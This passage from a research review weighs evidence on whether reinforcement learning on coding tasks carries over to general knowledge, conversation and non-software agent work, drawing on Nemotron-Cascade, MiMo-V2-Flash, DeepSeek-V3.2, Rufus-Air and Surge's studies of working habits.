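Even the mathematics run with a verifier raised the base model's AlpacaEval score by more than 25 points. This is weak evidence that checkable tasks teach good writing, because a base model has never learned to hold a conversation, and about a quarter of this one's Arena-Hard responses ran on until they hit the length limit. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already converse, is a better guide to coding RL on a modern instruct model. It scored 20.8% on AlpacaEval before RL, 23.3% after mathematics with a verifier, and 35.1% after chat with a reward model. Training a modern instruct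 model on code against a pass-or-fail check would therefore probably leave its conversation about as good as before.

### Why RL tends to forget less than imitation

Training a model on one subject by imitation can badly damage its performance on others. In the mathematics-only experiment by Huan and colleagues, both imitation runs sharply lowered the average score on tests that need little reasoning, while RL raised it from 45.7% to 53.2%. On HaluEval, a test of recognizing made-up information, RL raised the score from 35.7% to 40.7%, while the two imitation runs lowered it to 2.3% and 3.3%.

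The likely reason is that RL trains a model on its own attempts, which is called on-policy training. Each update changes the probability of text the model was already fairly likely to write, so it has less need to disturb the rest of what the model knows. Imitation trains the model to reproduce another model's wording, even when it would be unlikely to write that way itself. In the 2026 version of their paper, Huan and colleagues identify on-policy training as the cause and report that it helps transfer even when the training is supervised. By that account, replacing RL with imitation is risky mainly because the examples usually come from a different model.

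They also measured how far training moved the models' internal representations, but these results fit their explanation less well. On the tests that need little reasoning, the average shift was nearly the same for the RL model (36.9) and one of the imitation models (38.2), yet the two models' average scores differed by 32 points.

The experiment used mathematics, but the on-policy explanation does not depend on the subject. Wei and colleagues trained a model on software issues and found a weaker version of the same pattern in its general knowledge.

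### Code as one stage in a sequence

Developers rarely use coding RL by itself. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, NVIDIA trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters using RL in stages, first on human preferences, then on instruction following, mathematics, competitive programming, and finally software issues. Comparing scores after the mathematics stage with the final scores shows the combined effect of the two code stages.

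| | 8B, before code | 8B, after | 14B, before code | 14B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 67.4 | 71.1 | 72.4 | 74.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 30.6 | 37.2 | 39.7 | 43.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 75.0 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 77.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 65.7 | 66.5 | 67.6 | 69.6 |
| ArenaHard (open-ended) | 87.0 | 87.9 | 89.3 | 89.5 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 92.1 | 90.2 | 84.3 | 81.9 |

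Knowledge and open-ended scores stayed about the same or rose slightly after the code stages. The only consistent loss was about 2 points on IFEval, which checks whether a response follows rules such as a word limit. These results are better evidence than the controlled run on a 1.5B model, because these models started with real knowledge and the code stages clearly improved their programming.

Earlier stages unrelated to code did far more damage. Training on human preferences lowered the 8B model's IFEval score from 70.8% to 50.1%, because the responses people prefer don't always follow strict rules. The instruction-following stage then raised it to 90.4% but lowered the MMLU-Pro score by 3.3 points. NVIDIA attributes forgetting in RL mainly to rewards that conflict on similar prompts. A reward for passing tests seldom conflicts with one for a correct science answer, and programming prompts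 are very different from medical questions. NVIDIA also put the general stages first so that they couldn't overwrite the specialized skills.

Forgetting became more of a problem as the range of tasks grew, so for *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) added a way to recover lost skills from earlier checkpoints. The 30-billion-parameter model scored 87.2% on LiveCodeBench v6, compared with 68.3% for an NVIDIA model built on the same pretrained base, but its lead on MMLU-Pro was only 1.5 points. A similarly sized Qwen model beat it by 5.5 points on MMLU-Pro but trailed it by 12.6 on LiveCodeBench. Yang and colleagues call for stronger pretraining on knowledge.

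### Mixing tasks or merging specialists

A developer can also mix the subjects in one RL run instead of training on them in sequence, or train a specialist in each and combine them afterwards. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares these two methods using a 4-billion-parameter model that had first been trained on 14 million examples. A separate run on code alone raised the model's score on LiveCodeBench v5 from 55.9% to 65.0% and on GPQA-Diamond from 42.7% to 46.6%, while its IFEval score fell from 79.5% to 78.7%.

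Code RL therefore seems to have helped with science questions, but the gain was no larger than what quite unrelated training produced, so it is weak evidence that programming teaches scientific reasoning. RL on following instructions raised the GPQA-Diamond score to 49.6%, and RL on office-assistant tasks raised it to 46.1%. RL on mathematics raised it to 58.5%, more than RL on science did.

A model trained on all five subjects together scored 53.6% on GPQA-Diamond and 93.5% on IFEval. It scored 63.2% on LiveCodeBench v5, 1.8 points below the code specialist. Combining five specialist models gave almost the same scores, but mixing the subjects took only 58.3% as much computing time, so mixing seems the better choice.

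The researchers also asked each model to reread its full reasoning and judge whether its solutions were correct. The average judging score was 83.3 before RL, 77.5 after coding RL and 58.1 after mixed RL, while the combined specialists scored 81.0. Benchmark accuracy alone would not have shown these declines. The lower score after coding RL is also some evidence against the idea that coding RL makes a model better at checking its work in general.

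Mixing also gave poorer results on Hu and colleagues' small model, which they trained on 13,333 problems from each domain. Knowledge-heavy scores still fell by 2.2 points, compared with 4.0 in the worst single-domain run. Mathematics fell by 3.6 points, mostly because MATH500 dropped from 84.2% to 66.0%. That drop may not be real, because something about the later training or testing had probably changed. Their main mathematics run scored 87.1% on MATH500, but a checkpoint from another run scored 72.6% after one pass through the mathematics data.

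The two main ways to combine specialists are weight merging and distillation. Weight merging does arithmetic on the specialists' parameters and needs no further training. In *To Mix or To Merge*, a plain average of the five specialists scored 53.7% over nine benchmarks, while a merging method that drops small parameter changes and resolves conflicts in their direction scored 61.0%. Distillation, in which one student model learns from several teachers, scored 61.6%.

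Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes distillation on a much larger model, with 309 billion parameters. Xiaomi's aim was to avoid what it calls the see-saw effect, where improving one skill makes another worse. The student writes its own response, and a teacher for that subject grades every token:

advantage = ln(teacher's probability / student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.4, the advantage is +0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −1.39. Scoring each token this way provides far more information than a single pass or fail for the whole response, and it keeps the benefit of training on the student's own text.

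Distillation raised the student's SWE-bench Verified score from 67.8% to 73.4%, close to the best teacher's 74.2%. The student lost almost no knowledge, as MMLU-Pro went from 84.7% to 84.9% and GPQA-Diamond from 84.9% to 84.3%. But its score on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard fell from 90.1% to 86.2%. The best teacher for that test was the student's own earlier version, whose grades start at zero and correct the student only once it has drifted. This correction was evidently too weak to prevent the drop. Training on code may not have caused it, since the same process also taught mathematics, web search and tool use, and Xiaomi reports a gain of 4.1 points on Arena-Hard's hard prompts.

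## Whether agentic coding RL improves agent work outside software

An agent that rebooks a flight works much like one that repairs a repository, calling tools and reading the results over many steps. If coding RL improves any work that involves no code, customer service and web research should be among the most likely cases. Two large laboratories have published conflicting evidence. Xiaomi reports that agentic coding RL improved other agent work. DeepSeek reports no such improvement from RL on code and web search, but it did find one from RL on a few thousand artificial tasks outside programming.

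The two results conflict less than they seem to. Xiaomi's gains on customer service were probably only a few points, and DeepSeek compared models with different training histories, which could easily hide a gain that small. Both results fit the view that training on code alone helps a little and practice with a variety of tools helps much more.

### Xiaomi's code agent

Before Xiaomi distilled MiMo-V2-Flash from several teachers, it trained a specialist with agentic coding RL. The specialist started from a checkpoint already trained on millions of supervised examples of conversation, reasoning, coding and agent tasks. Most of its RL tasks came from real GitHub issues. The specialist could run shell commands, replace text in a file and declare the job finished, and unit tests determined its reward. Xiaomi gave it very short instructions and no set workflow so that it would learn good working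 practices during training.

Xiaomi used an automated system to turn repository snapshots into working environments in eight programming languages, with a success rate of about 70%. It also made about 30,000 terminal tasks from questions on Stack Overflow and Stack Exchange. For a separate set of web design tasks, another model used a video of the finished page to score how it looked and worked.

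The training curve covers about 120,000 environments. Xiaomi reports that agentic coding RL improved performance on other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning as well as coding, and takes this as a sign that agentic training develops problem-solving skills that transfer to a wide range of tasks. It shows the gains in a chart but doesn't give figures in the text.

The run probably used only code, though the wording leaves some doubt. The same passage begins by describing training on all of Xiaomi's agent tasks, which include 150,000 search tasks and 50,000 general tool-use tasks. But the code tasks alone, 90,000 with real prompts and 30,000 with synthesized ones, add up to exactly the 120,000 used in the run.

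Xiaomi also reports scores that suggest how large the gains could have been. For each benchmark, it lists the scores of the model before distillation and of its best teacher. On SWE-bench Verified, the best teacher was 6.4 points ahead, so the code agent probably gained about that much on the work it practiced. On τ²-Bench, the model before distillation scored 75.9% and the best teacher scored 79.6%. If the code agent was a candidate for best teacher there too, it gained at most 3.7 points on customer service, and the transfer ratio would be at most 0.58.

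The same reasoning also casts doubt on the claim about general reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard academic questions), the best teacher was the starting model, which would mean that no specialist, including the code agent, had beaten it. But Xiaomi may have assigned teachers by subject, without trying the code agent on every test. In that case, these results aren't evidence against the general reasoning claim, but the limit of 3.7 points on τ²-Bench doesn't hold either.

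### DeepSeek's comparison

The contrary result comes from DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), on a model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek wanted to know whether RL on artificial tasks would improve a model's work with real tools. It had an AI agent build the tasks in several steps:

1. The agent receives a category, such as planning a trip, and collects relevant data in a database.
2. It writes a set of tools for working with that data.
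3. It writes a simple task, a program that solves it and another that checks the answer. The solution has to go through the tools and can't read the database directly.
4. It makes the task harder, adding tools where necessary.

DeepSeek kept only the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. In one task, a traveller wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, attraction or restaurant. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, lunch and dinner that day must cost no more than 350 yuan together, and the rules are looser for cheaper hotels. Finding a plan that meets every condition takes a long search, but a program can check a plan immediately.

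DeepSeek then trained V3.2's supervised checkpoint on these tasks alone, with reasoning switched off. Scores rose substantially on τ²-Bench, MCP-Universe and MCP-Mark, which also tests work with real tool servers, including GitHub and a web browser. DeepSeek compared these results with those of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, whose agent training had covered only code and search. It concluded that RL on code and search alone did not improve scores on any of the three benchmarks.

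This was not a clean ablation, which would change one ingredient and keep the rest the same. DeepSeek compared V3.2-Exp with the supervised checkpoint of a later model, not with the checkpoint from which V3.2-Exp's own RL began. V3.2-Exp had also gone through RL on reasoning and human preferences in the same stage as its agent training. The later supervised checkpoint had learned from specialist models in several fields, including general agent tasks.

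Suppose, using invented figures, that V3.2-Exp scored 60% on τ²-Bench before RL and 68% afterwards, while the later checkpoint started at 68% because it had learned from better examples. The comparison would show no benefit from RL on code and search, even though that RL had added 8 points. If V3.2-Exp had the stronger start instead, the comparison would overstate the benefit. To measure the effect of RL, we would need V3.2-Exp's score before RL.

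DeepSeek also tested V3.2-Exp on 50 of the artificial tasks. It solved 12% in one attempt and 26% within four, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 34% in one attempt and GPT-5 solved 62%. DeepSeek had used V3.2-Exp to build the tasks and kept raising their difficulty in the process, so many were bound to end up near the limit of what that model could do. Its low scores are therefore weak evidence of poor transfer from code and search to planning trips.

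### Why the reports might disagree

The two tests differed in almost every respect that could matter.

| | Xiaomi | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Code-agent tasks | about 120,000 | 24,667 |
| Other agent training | apparently none | web search |
| Point of comparison | the run's own starting checkpoint | a later model's supervised checkpoint |
| Reported effect outside software | improvement | no improvement |

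The starting checkpoint is the most likely reason the Xiaomi and DeepSeek results conflict, because this explanation requires no special theory of how models learn. Unlike DeepSeek's comparison, Xiaomi's controls for any skill the starting checkpoint already had, because Xiaomi compared its code agent with that checkpoint.

Supervised examples of agent work may matter in a different way, by teaching a model customer service skills that RL on code could then make it use more reliably. A model that never learned those skills would have none to use. Xiaomi's model scored 92.7% on the telecom part of τ²-Bench before distillation, so it clearly had them. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case, an open model trained at Amazon that scored 74.0% on the retail part before any agentic RL. Its supervised data included AReaL-tau2-data, apparently named after the benchmark.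 But DeepSeek's later checkpoint had also learned from agent specialists, so this explains the conflicting results only if V3.2-Exp's starting checkpoint had not.

Switching reasoning on raised the finished *DeepSeek-V3.2*'s scores on tool-use tests by 3.1 points on τ²-Bench, 7.3 on MCP-Universe and 11.5 on MCP-Mark, but by only 1.0 on SWE-bench Verified. If coding RL mainly improves the reasoning a model does before it acts, a test with reasoning switched off would miss most of the benefit. DeepSeek switched it off when training on the artificial tasks, to exclude the effect of long reasoning, and presumably compared the models in the same mode. This explanation is plausible and would be easy to check.

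Xiaomi also used nearly five times as many code-agent tasks as DeepSeek. DeepSeek's total excludes 5,908 problems in mathematics, logic and data science that the model solved by running code in a notebook. DeepSeek's counts are for V3.2, and V3.2-Exp may have had fewer. Perhaps transfer appears only after a very large amount of training. A greater variety of programming languages can't be the reason, since both laboratories covered eight. Even if quantity matters, code looks like an inefficient way to teach general tool use, because DeepSeek got substantial gains from 4,417 general tasks, about 1/27 as many as in Xiaomi's code run.

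Results could also conflict because of the choice of benchmark or the way a laboratory runs it. Scores on τ²-Bench depend heavily on the model that plays the customer. When Chang and colleagues changed only that model, from Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-4.5-Air's retail score rose from 57.0% to 80.7%. In its main results, DeepSeek had the model under test also play the customer. If it did the same in this comparison, each checkpoint dealt with a different simulated customer, and a difference in scores could reflect how clearly the customer explained the problem.

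DeepSeek found that the finished V3.2 often rechecked its work so much that it exceeded the 128,000-token limit, especially on MCP-Mark's GitHub and browser tasks. If coding RL encourages this rechecking, it could raise scores on short tasks and lower them on long ones.

### Rufus-Air, stage by stage

Chang and colleagues trained one model in stages and tested it between them, which avoids DeepSeek's problem of comparing models with separate training histories. They started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning and RL on reasoning, contest programming and instruction following, the model went through three agentic stages: general tool use, coding, and web search.

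The general stage used about 2,000 tasks in artificial environments, each with its own database and tools. One task was to create a playlist of an artist's most popular tracks on a music service, and a program then checked the database. The coding stage used about 4,000 terminal and repository tasks. The model's only tool in this stage ran shell commands, and its reward was pass-or-fail, based on tests.

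The table shows scores in percent. MCP-Atlas has 1,000 tasks on 36 real tool servers. Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a corrected edition of version 2.0. A dash means Chang and colleagues did not report the score at that point.

| | Before general stage | After general stage | After coding stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, retail | 74.0 | 83.8 | – |
| MCP-Atlas | 35.0 | 42.8 | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | – | 65.6 | 67.8 |
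| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | – | 38.8 | 40.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 71.2 | 73.4 | 75.6 |
| AIME 2026 | 87.1 | 87.6 | 87.4 |
| IFEval | 94.7 | 96.2 | 95.7 |

In the general stage, training on a small number of artificial tasks raised scores on customer service and on real tool servers by 8 to 10 points, which agrees with DeepSeek's positive finding. The two dashes in the last column mark missing scores that would bear most directly on the disagreement with Xiaomi. Chang and colleagues found that the coding stage did very little harm to mathematics and instruction following, but they didn't test whether it improved customer service or general tool use.

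Its effect on programming was also small. The gain on Terminal-Bench was little more than one task out of 89. If each score averages four attempts per task, as most of the paper's scores do, random variation in the answers could give that gain a standard error of up to 3.7 points. The gain on SWE-bench Verified was about 11 issues out of 500, with a standard error of up to 1.5 points, so it is more likely to be real. LiveCodeBench rose by 2.3 points, but it had already risen by 2.2 in the general stage, which involved no programming, so practice at writing code may explain little of the later gain.

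Chang and colleagues ran this stage for as long as their computing budget allowed rather than until the model stopped improving, and left about 10,000 available repository tasks unused. They report that the gain on SWE-bench Verified had disappeared by the final model, which scored 65.6% again, although its Terminal-Bench score had risen to 42.7%. They didn't run either benchmark between the search stage and the last stage, which trained on human preferences, so they can't tell which of the two stages caused the changes.

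The final model scored 45.3% on MCP-Atlas, 2.5 points more than after the general stage. It went through coding, search and preference training in between, so coding may have contributed some, all or none of the gain. Together, the three stages did no visible damage to general tool use.

It is unclear whether the coding stage improved Rufus-Air's web search, because Chang and colleagues report no earlier score on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. After the coding stage, and before any RL on search, the model scored 34.2%, compared with 22.7% for the original developer's finished version of GLM-4.5-Air. That difference could come from Rufus-Air's supervised data, which contained many examples of web research. The later search stage added 3.0 points.

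Rufus-Air is good evidence that general tool-use training works, but very weak evidence about transfer from coding. A short run that barely improved coding would be unlikely to improve much else, even if Xiaomi is right.

### Evidence from other models

Of the two finished versions of GLM-4.5-Air-Base that Chang and colleagues used for comparison, the one that was better at contest programming was worse at tool use. INTELLECT-3 beat GLM-4.5-Air on LiveCodeBench by 70.1% to 59.6%, but lost to it on MCP-Atlas by 26.0% to 35.9%. It also did worse on SWE-bench Verified, at 46.0% against 50.6%. Their developers trained them differently in many ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it shows that a model can be better at contest programming without being better at agent work, even within software.

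Yang and colleagues' results show how far training on repairs carries over within software. In one stage of training, Nemotron-Cascade 2 received the relevant files and wrote a repair without using tools. Another model judged the repair, because most of the tasks had no environment to run it in. This stage raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 41.9% to 44.3% in a similar tool-free setting, and from 49.8% to 50.8% when the model had to find the files and make the changes itself in an agent harness called OpenHands.

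Yang and colleagues conclude that improvements in code repair carry over to agent work. But the gain in agent work is less than half the gain in code repair, and could be due to chance. If so little carries over to another way of doing the same job, little would probably carry over to an airline's help desk. However, this stage of training gave the model no practice at working over many steps, which is the part of agentic coding that customer service shares.

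An earlier stage of Nemotron-Cascade 2 trained the model to use tools but not to code. About 55% of the tasks were multiple-choice science questions, 30% required office tools and 15% required answers in a fixed structure. Yang and colleagues report consistent improvement on τ²-Bench over roughly 70 training steps but don't give the size of the gain. As in the general stage of Rufus-Air, customer service performance improved through practice in other tool-use settings.

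The finished model also did much better at software than Nemotron-3-Nano, which NVIDIA built on the same pretrained base. It scored 11.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 12.6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0. It also scored 9.9 points higher on τ²-Bench, a customer-service test, but 0.9 points lower on BFCL v4, a test of calling functions correctly. The τ²-Bench gain can't count as transfer from code, because the model had also trained on conversations with tools and on office tasks. The BFCL result is more informative, because the two models scored about the same despite the finished model's large gains in software and direct practice with tools.

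### Turning coding problems into tool-use tasks

Coding problems can also be turned into environments for training tool use. Du, Gong and colleagues (2025) do this in *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym*, because agents trained on narrow tasks cope badly with new tools and unfamiliar workflows. They reason that running a program has many of the same structures as real work.

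For example, a programming exercise might ask for the cheapest way to fill a set of orders from several warehouses. A program that solves it has to look up stock, compare prices, remember what it has already assigned and change course when a warehouse runs out. In an environment built from that exercise, the model could do the same things itself, one tool call at a time, and never write a program. The exercise would still have a correct answer, so a computer could score the result. (This is an invented example of the idea, not one of their tasks.)

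This kind of training rewards models for using tools rather than writing code, so it falls outside the usual meaning of coding RL. If a model trained in CodeGym became better at customer service, that would support the breadth view more than the general-skills view, because it would show that programming problems are a good source of varied practice. It would not show whether learning to write programs improves customer service.

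DeepSeek's artificial tasks work on a similar principle. An AI agent wrote every tool in them as a function, and programs solve and check each task. A developer with a model that writes good code can therefore produce general training environments cheaply. This could be the most important way that progress in coding helps with other agent work, even if almost nothing transfers directly. It would also weaken one objection to the breadth view, that somebody has to build all those environments by hand.

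### The experiment that would decide

Published experiments rarely test whether agentic coding RL improves agent work outside software. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) points out that most open work trains on one domain, typically code or mathematics, and reports gains in that same domain.

In *MCP-Universe RL*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) came close to running the experiment needed to answer this question. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model with 20 billion parameters, separately on software repair, web research and general tool use, with the same algorithm and settings each time. Over training, the success rate rose from about 11% to 43% on software, from 22% to 52% on web research and from 48% to 55% on general tool use.

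The researchers tested each model only on the kind of task it was trained on, because they wanted to show that their training system works in all three domains. Testing every trained model on all three kinds of task would provide the missing comparisons without any new training. If the model trained on software tasks solved clearly more of the general tasks than gpt-oss-20b did before training, that would support Xiaomi's claim. A failure to improve would be weaker evidence against it, since the model is small and even training directly on the general tasks raised its success rate by only about 7 points.

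A decisive version of the experiment would train several copies of a larger model from one supervised checkpoint, using the same amount of compute for each. One copy would be trained only on agentic coding, one only on general tool use, and one on both. Another, trained on mathematics, would show how much improvement comes from RL of any kind. To test the role of supervised examples, the researchers would repeat all of this from a second checkpoint trained without examples of general agent work. They would also test the coding copy after 25,000 and 120,000 tasks, with reasoning on and off.

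All the copies would have to serve the same simulated customer on τ²-Bench. A second test, such as MCP-Universe without its GitHub tasks, would show whether any gain extends beyond customer service. The possible results point to different explanations:

| Effect of coding RL on other agent work | Likely reason for the conflict |
|---|---|
| It helps from both checkpoints and at both task counts | DeepSeek's comparison hid a real gain |
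| It helps only after 120,000 tasks | DeepSeek's model had too little practice |
| It helps only the checkpoint with agent examples | Coding RL draws out skills learned by imitation |
| It helps only with reasoning switched on | DeepSeek's setting missed the gain |
| It helps no more than mathematics does | Xiaomi's gain came from RL in general, not from code |

The test would need to be quite precise. τ²-Bench has 279 tasks, and four attempts at each would give a standard error of up to 1.8 points on the difference between two copies, which is barely small enough to detect a true gain of 3.7 points. Sixteen attempts would reduce that to 0.9. Repeating the training two or three times would matter just as much, because two runs on identical tasks can end up several points apart.

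The laboratories could narrow the disagreement much sooner, because each only needs to test a checkpoint from a run it has already finished. DeepSeek could publish V3.2-Exp's scores from just before RL began. Xiaomi could confirm that its run used only code and publish the code agent's score on τ²-Bench.

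## Which working habits carry over between kinds of agent work

Xiaomi and DeepSeek disagree about scores, and scores alone can't show what a model learned. Researchers can also compare how a model works before and after training. If coding RL teaches a model to check its results, the extra checking should appear in its commands and edits. Surge AI published two such studies in 2026, one of a model trained on coding tasks and one of a model trained on office tasks. Surge sells training data, so it benefits if customers believe that a few hundred of its tasks can improve many skills. Both studies have serious gaps, but they describe working habits in unusual detail.

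### Habits learned from coding tasks

In the October 2026 study, Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code in one pass through 1,700 coding tasks, with a reward that rose with the share of checks passed but was zero if the model broke any existing behaviour. They tested the model on six benchmarks, including SWE-Bench Pro, a harder variant of SWE-bench with 731 issues that require changes to several files. The six also included Terminal-Bench 3 and its corrected edition, Terminal-Bench 4, so those two results overlap.

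| Benchmark | Tasks | Harness | Before (%) | After (%) | 95% interval for the gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | mini-swe-agent | 60.1 | 64.8 | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | mini-swe-agent | 31.0 | 43.4 | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | Terminus 2 | 67.4 | 82.0 | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | mini-swe-agent | 1.4 | 12.1 | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | mini-swe-agent | 0.0 | 7.6 | 0.6 to 16.5 |
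| SWE-Marathon | 20 | Claude Code | 5.0 | 25.0 | −3.2 to 42.3 |

All six scores rose, by 4.7 to 20.0 points, though three of the intervals include zero. The pooled gain, counting Terminal-Bench 3 and 4 once, is 7.0 points, with an interval of 3.0 to 11.0. The pooled gain is a much better guide to the size of the effect than the 20-point gain on SWE-Marathon.

The original model could already do most of the work. In Surge's own run, it failed 83 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks, but the median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. Mehta and colleagues read pairs of attempts at the same task, one from before training and one from after, and found that four habits had changed.

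The trained model kept track of every requirement until the end. One task had 20 requirements for an addition to FastAPI, a framework for web services. The original model built nearly all of it but put two functions in the wrong place, and 16 of the 137 tests failed. The trained model put them where the specification required and passed every test. It also wrote its own tests from the specification, whereas the original model tended to test only the cases its code already handled. Before editing, the trained model noted what had to stay the same. When a task supplied nothing to compare a result with, it built an independent check.

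The best example of an independent check comes from a task that required a solver for a two-dimensional equation. The original model treated the problem as effectively one-dimensional, wrote a solver on that basis, and tested it on data it had made under the same assumption, so the test could not have exposed the mistake. The trained model instead chose a two-dimensional answer, worked out which input would produce it, and ran its solver on that input.

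A simple equation shows why this works. Suppose a solver must find *u* from *f*, where *f* is the sum of the second derivatives of *u* in the *x* and *y* directions. If we choose *u* = sin *x* sin *y*, then *f* = −2 sin *x* sin *y*. Given this *f*, a correct solver returns sin *x* sin *y*, but one that ignores the *y* direction returns twice that. In the real task, the trained model learned from this check, before submitting its work, that its solver was unstable.

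These examples are persuasive about individual tasks, but Mehta and colleagues concentrated on tasks that the original model failed and the trained model passed, so the trained model's attempt was bound to look more careful. To show that a habit became more common, they would have to count it across all attempts, including failures. One of the four habits also had little room to improve on DeepSWE, because the original model had left existing behaviour intact in 84% of its 83 failed attempts.

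Across all attempts, the trained model also took fewer steps. Its median on DeepSWE was 98, compared with 150 before training, and on Terminal-Bench 3 the median dropped from 102 to 78. This makes it unlikely that the model had simply learned to keep trying for longer.

Mehta and colleagues trace each habit to the design of the training. For example, an attempt that drops a requirement loses that requirement's share of the reward, and because the tests are hidden, the model has to decide for itself what to check. This explanation is sensible, but they trained only one version of the model. Training a second copy on the same tasks with an ordinary pass-or-fail reward would show whether partial credit and the zero reward for broken behaviour made any difference.

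All six benchmarks test coding or terminal work. The terminal tasks cover subjects including science, hardware and media, but in all of them the model works through a command line and automated checks decide the result. The study therefore did not measure transfer to other kinds of work, such as customer service or office work. Some of the four habits would clearly be useful there, but it is harder to see how an airline's customer service agent, for example, could build an independent check on whether to believe a passenger's story.

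### Whether the habits survive a new harness

A habit that depends on one harness has limited value, since customers run the same model in many programs. Zhang and colleagues predicted that training in an ordinary coding harness would transfer poorly to a new one. Surge's results are some evidence against that prediction.

The model was trained in a harness resembling mini-swe-agent, a very simple program in which the model can only run shell commands. Mehta and colleagues tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Marathon using Terminus 2 and Claude Code, which have different tools, instructions and control loops, and it gained 14.6 and 20.0 points. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 gain is the better evidence because it amounts to 13 more tasks solved, but Surge never ran the original model on that benchmark and used a score from an outside evaluator, Artificial Analysis. That score is probably sound,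 because another evaluator, Vals AI, got 67.0% with the same harness.

So the benefit seems to carry over to a new harness, at least within terminal work. How much of it carries over is unknown, because Surge ran no benchmark under both a familiar and an unfamiliar harness. The test may also have been easy. Kimi K2.7 Code was a finished coding model before Surge trained it, and its developer may well have used many harnesses. If so, the model could already cope with a new harness, and RL only had to preserve that ability. A model with experience of just one harness would be a harder test.

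### From office work to software

Surge's August 2026 study tested transfer in the opposite direction, from office work to software engineering. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) and a companion paper, *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, describe the same training run. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model with 122 billion parameters, on 363 tasks that involved things like spreadsheets, calendars and web research, but no software engineering. A typical successful attempt took 30 to 40 rounds of tool calls.

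| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 held-out office tasks | 10.0 | 27.5 |
| Toolathlon | 22.2 | 31.8 |
| τ²-Bench | 54.8 | 60.1 |
| BFCL v4 (function calling) | 55.7 | 59.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 20.5 | 26.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 44.9 | 47.7 |

The gain on SWE-Bench Pro is the most surprising, and it is also one of the most reliable because the benchmark has 731 tasks. The gain on Toolathlon is less surprising, because Surge modelled its training tasks on that benchmark and reused some of its tools. The score on Terminal-Bench 2 rose by only two or three tasks. The training tasks also included work with terminals and shell commands, so they were closer to software work than the phrase "office work" suggests.

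Ritchie and colleagues measured habits across all 731 pairs of attempts on SWE-Bench Pro, not just the successes, which makes their evidence considerably stronger than the examples from Kimi. The share of attempts in which the model ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, and the share in which it kept editing after a test had passed rose from 5.9% to 12.9%. The model also began testing earlier. It made slightly fewer calls to look things up, but it also reread less. The average patch shrank from 415.5 added lines to 111.7.

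The share of attempts with a formal test rose by about 36 percentage points, but the share of tasks solved rose by less than 6. At least 47% of the trained model's attempts included a formal test and still failed. A habit of checking may carry over easily but help only when the model can write a good test and fix the problems it reveals.

The paired examples suggest that similar mistakes occur in both kinds of work. In an office task, the original model had to plan a student's timetable using only second-year courses. It correctly ruled out a first-year statistics course, then added it while fixing an overloaded semester. In a software task, it wrote a parser that correctly preserved line breaks, then changed the parser to pass an outdated test. In each case, while fixing a small problem, the model broke a requirement it had followed earlier. The trained model avoided both mistakes.

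Again, these examples come only from tasks that the trained model newly solved. There were 77 of those on SWE-Bench Pro, but the net gain, calculated from the scores, was only about 42 tasks. If both figures come from the same runs, the trained model failed about 35 tasks that the original model had solved. That isn't certain, because on the held-out office tasks Ritchie and colleagues count 12 newly solved tasks, yet a score of 27.5% means that the trained model solved only 11 altogether. If the loss of 35 tasks is real, reading those attempts would be at least as informative as reading the successes, because they could show whether training also introduced bad habits.

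### Why the office study leaves the main question open

The new habits could have come from either supervised fine-tuning or RL, because Surge used both and reports scores only for the final model. The original model solved too few of the office tasks for RL to work with a pass-or-fail reward, so Surge first fine-tuned it on 3,000 successful attempts by a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, and then used RL on the same tasks.

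Imitation is a serious possible explanation for the change. Kimi K2.6's attempts show how that model works, including how often it stops to check something. Surge excluded software from the tasks, but Kimi K2.6 may have learned to be careful partly through its own training on code. If so, the office examples may have passed on a habit that began in software and then carried back over to software tasks. Testing the checkpoint between the two stages would show how much of the change came from imitation.

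The RL reward could also have improved scores on almost any agent benchmark, because it directly rewarded trying and finishing. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* describes a minimum reward for effort on attempts that met less than half of the criteria. The model earned 0.05 for each tool call, up to 0.30, plus 0.05 for finishing normally and 0.05 for using several different tools. An attempt that met no criteria could therefore earn 0.40, the same as one that met 4 of 10 criteria but earned little credit for effort. The effort reward is a poorer explanation for the rise in testing, because it gave no specific credit for testing and the number of lookups on SWE-Bench Pro fell slightly.

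The study also had only one training run and no comparison with an equal amount of coding practice, so 363 software tasks might have raised the SWE-Bench Pro score much more. Further passes through the office tasks didn't help, and performance eventually declined. Surge suggests that more variety might be more useful than more repetition, which agrees with the breadth view.

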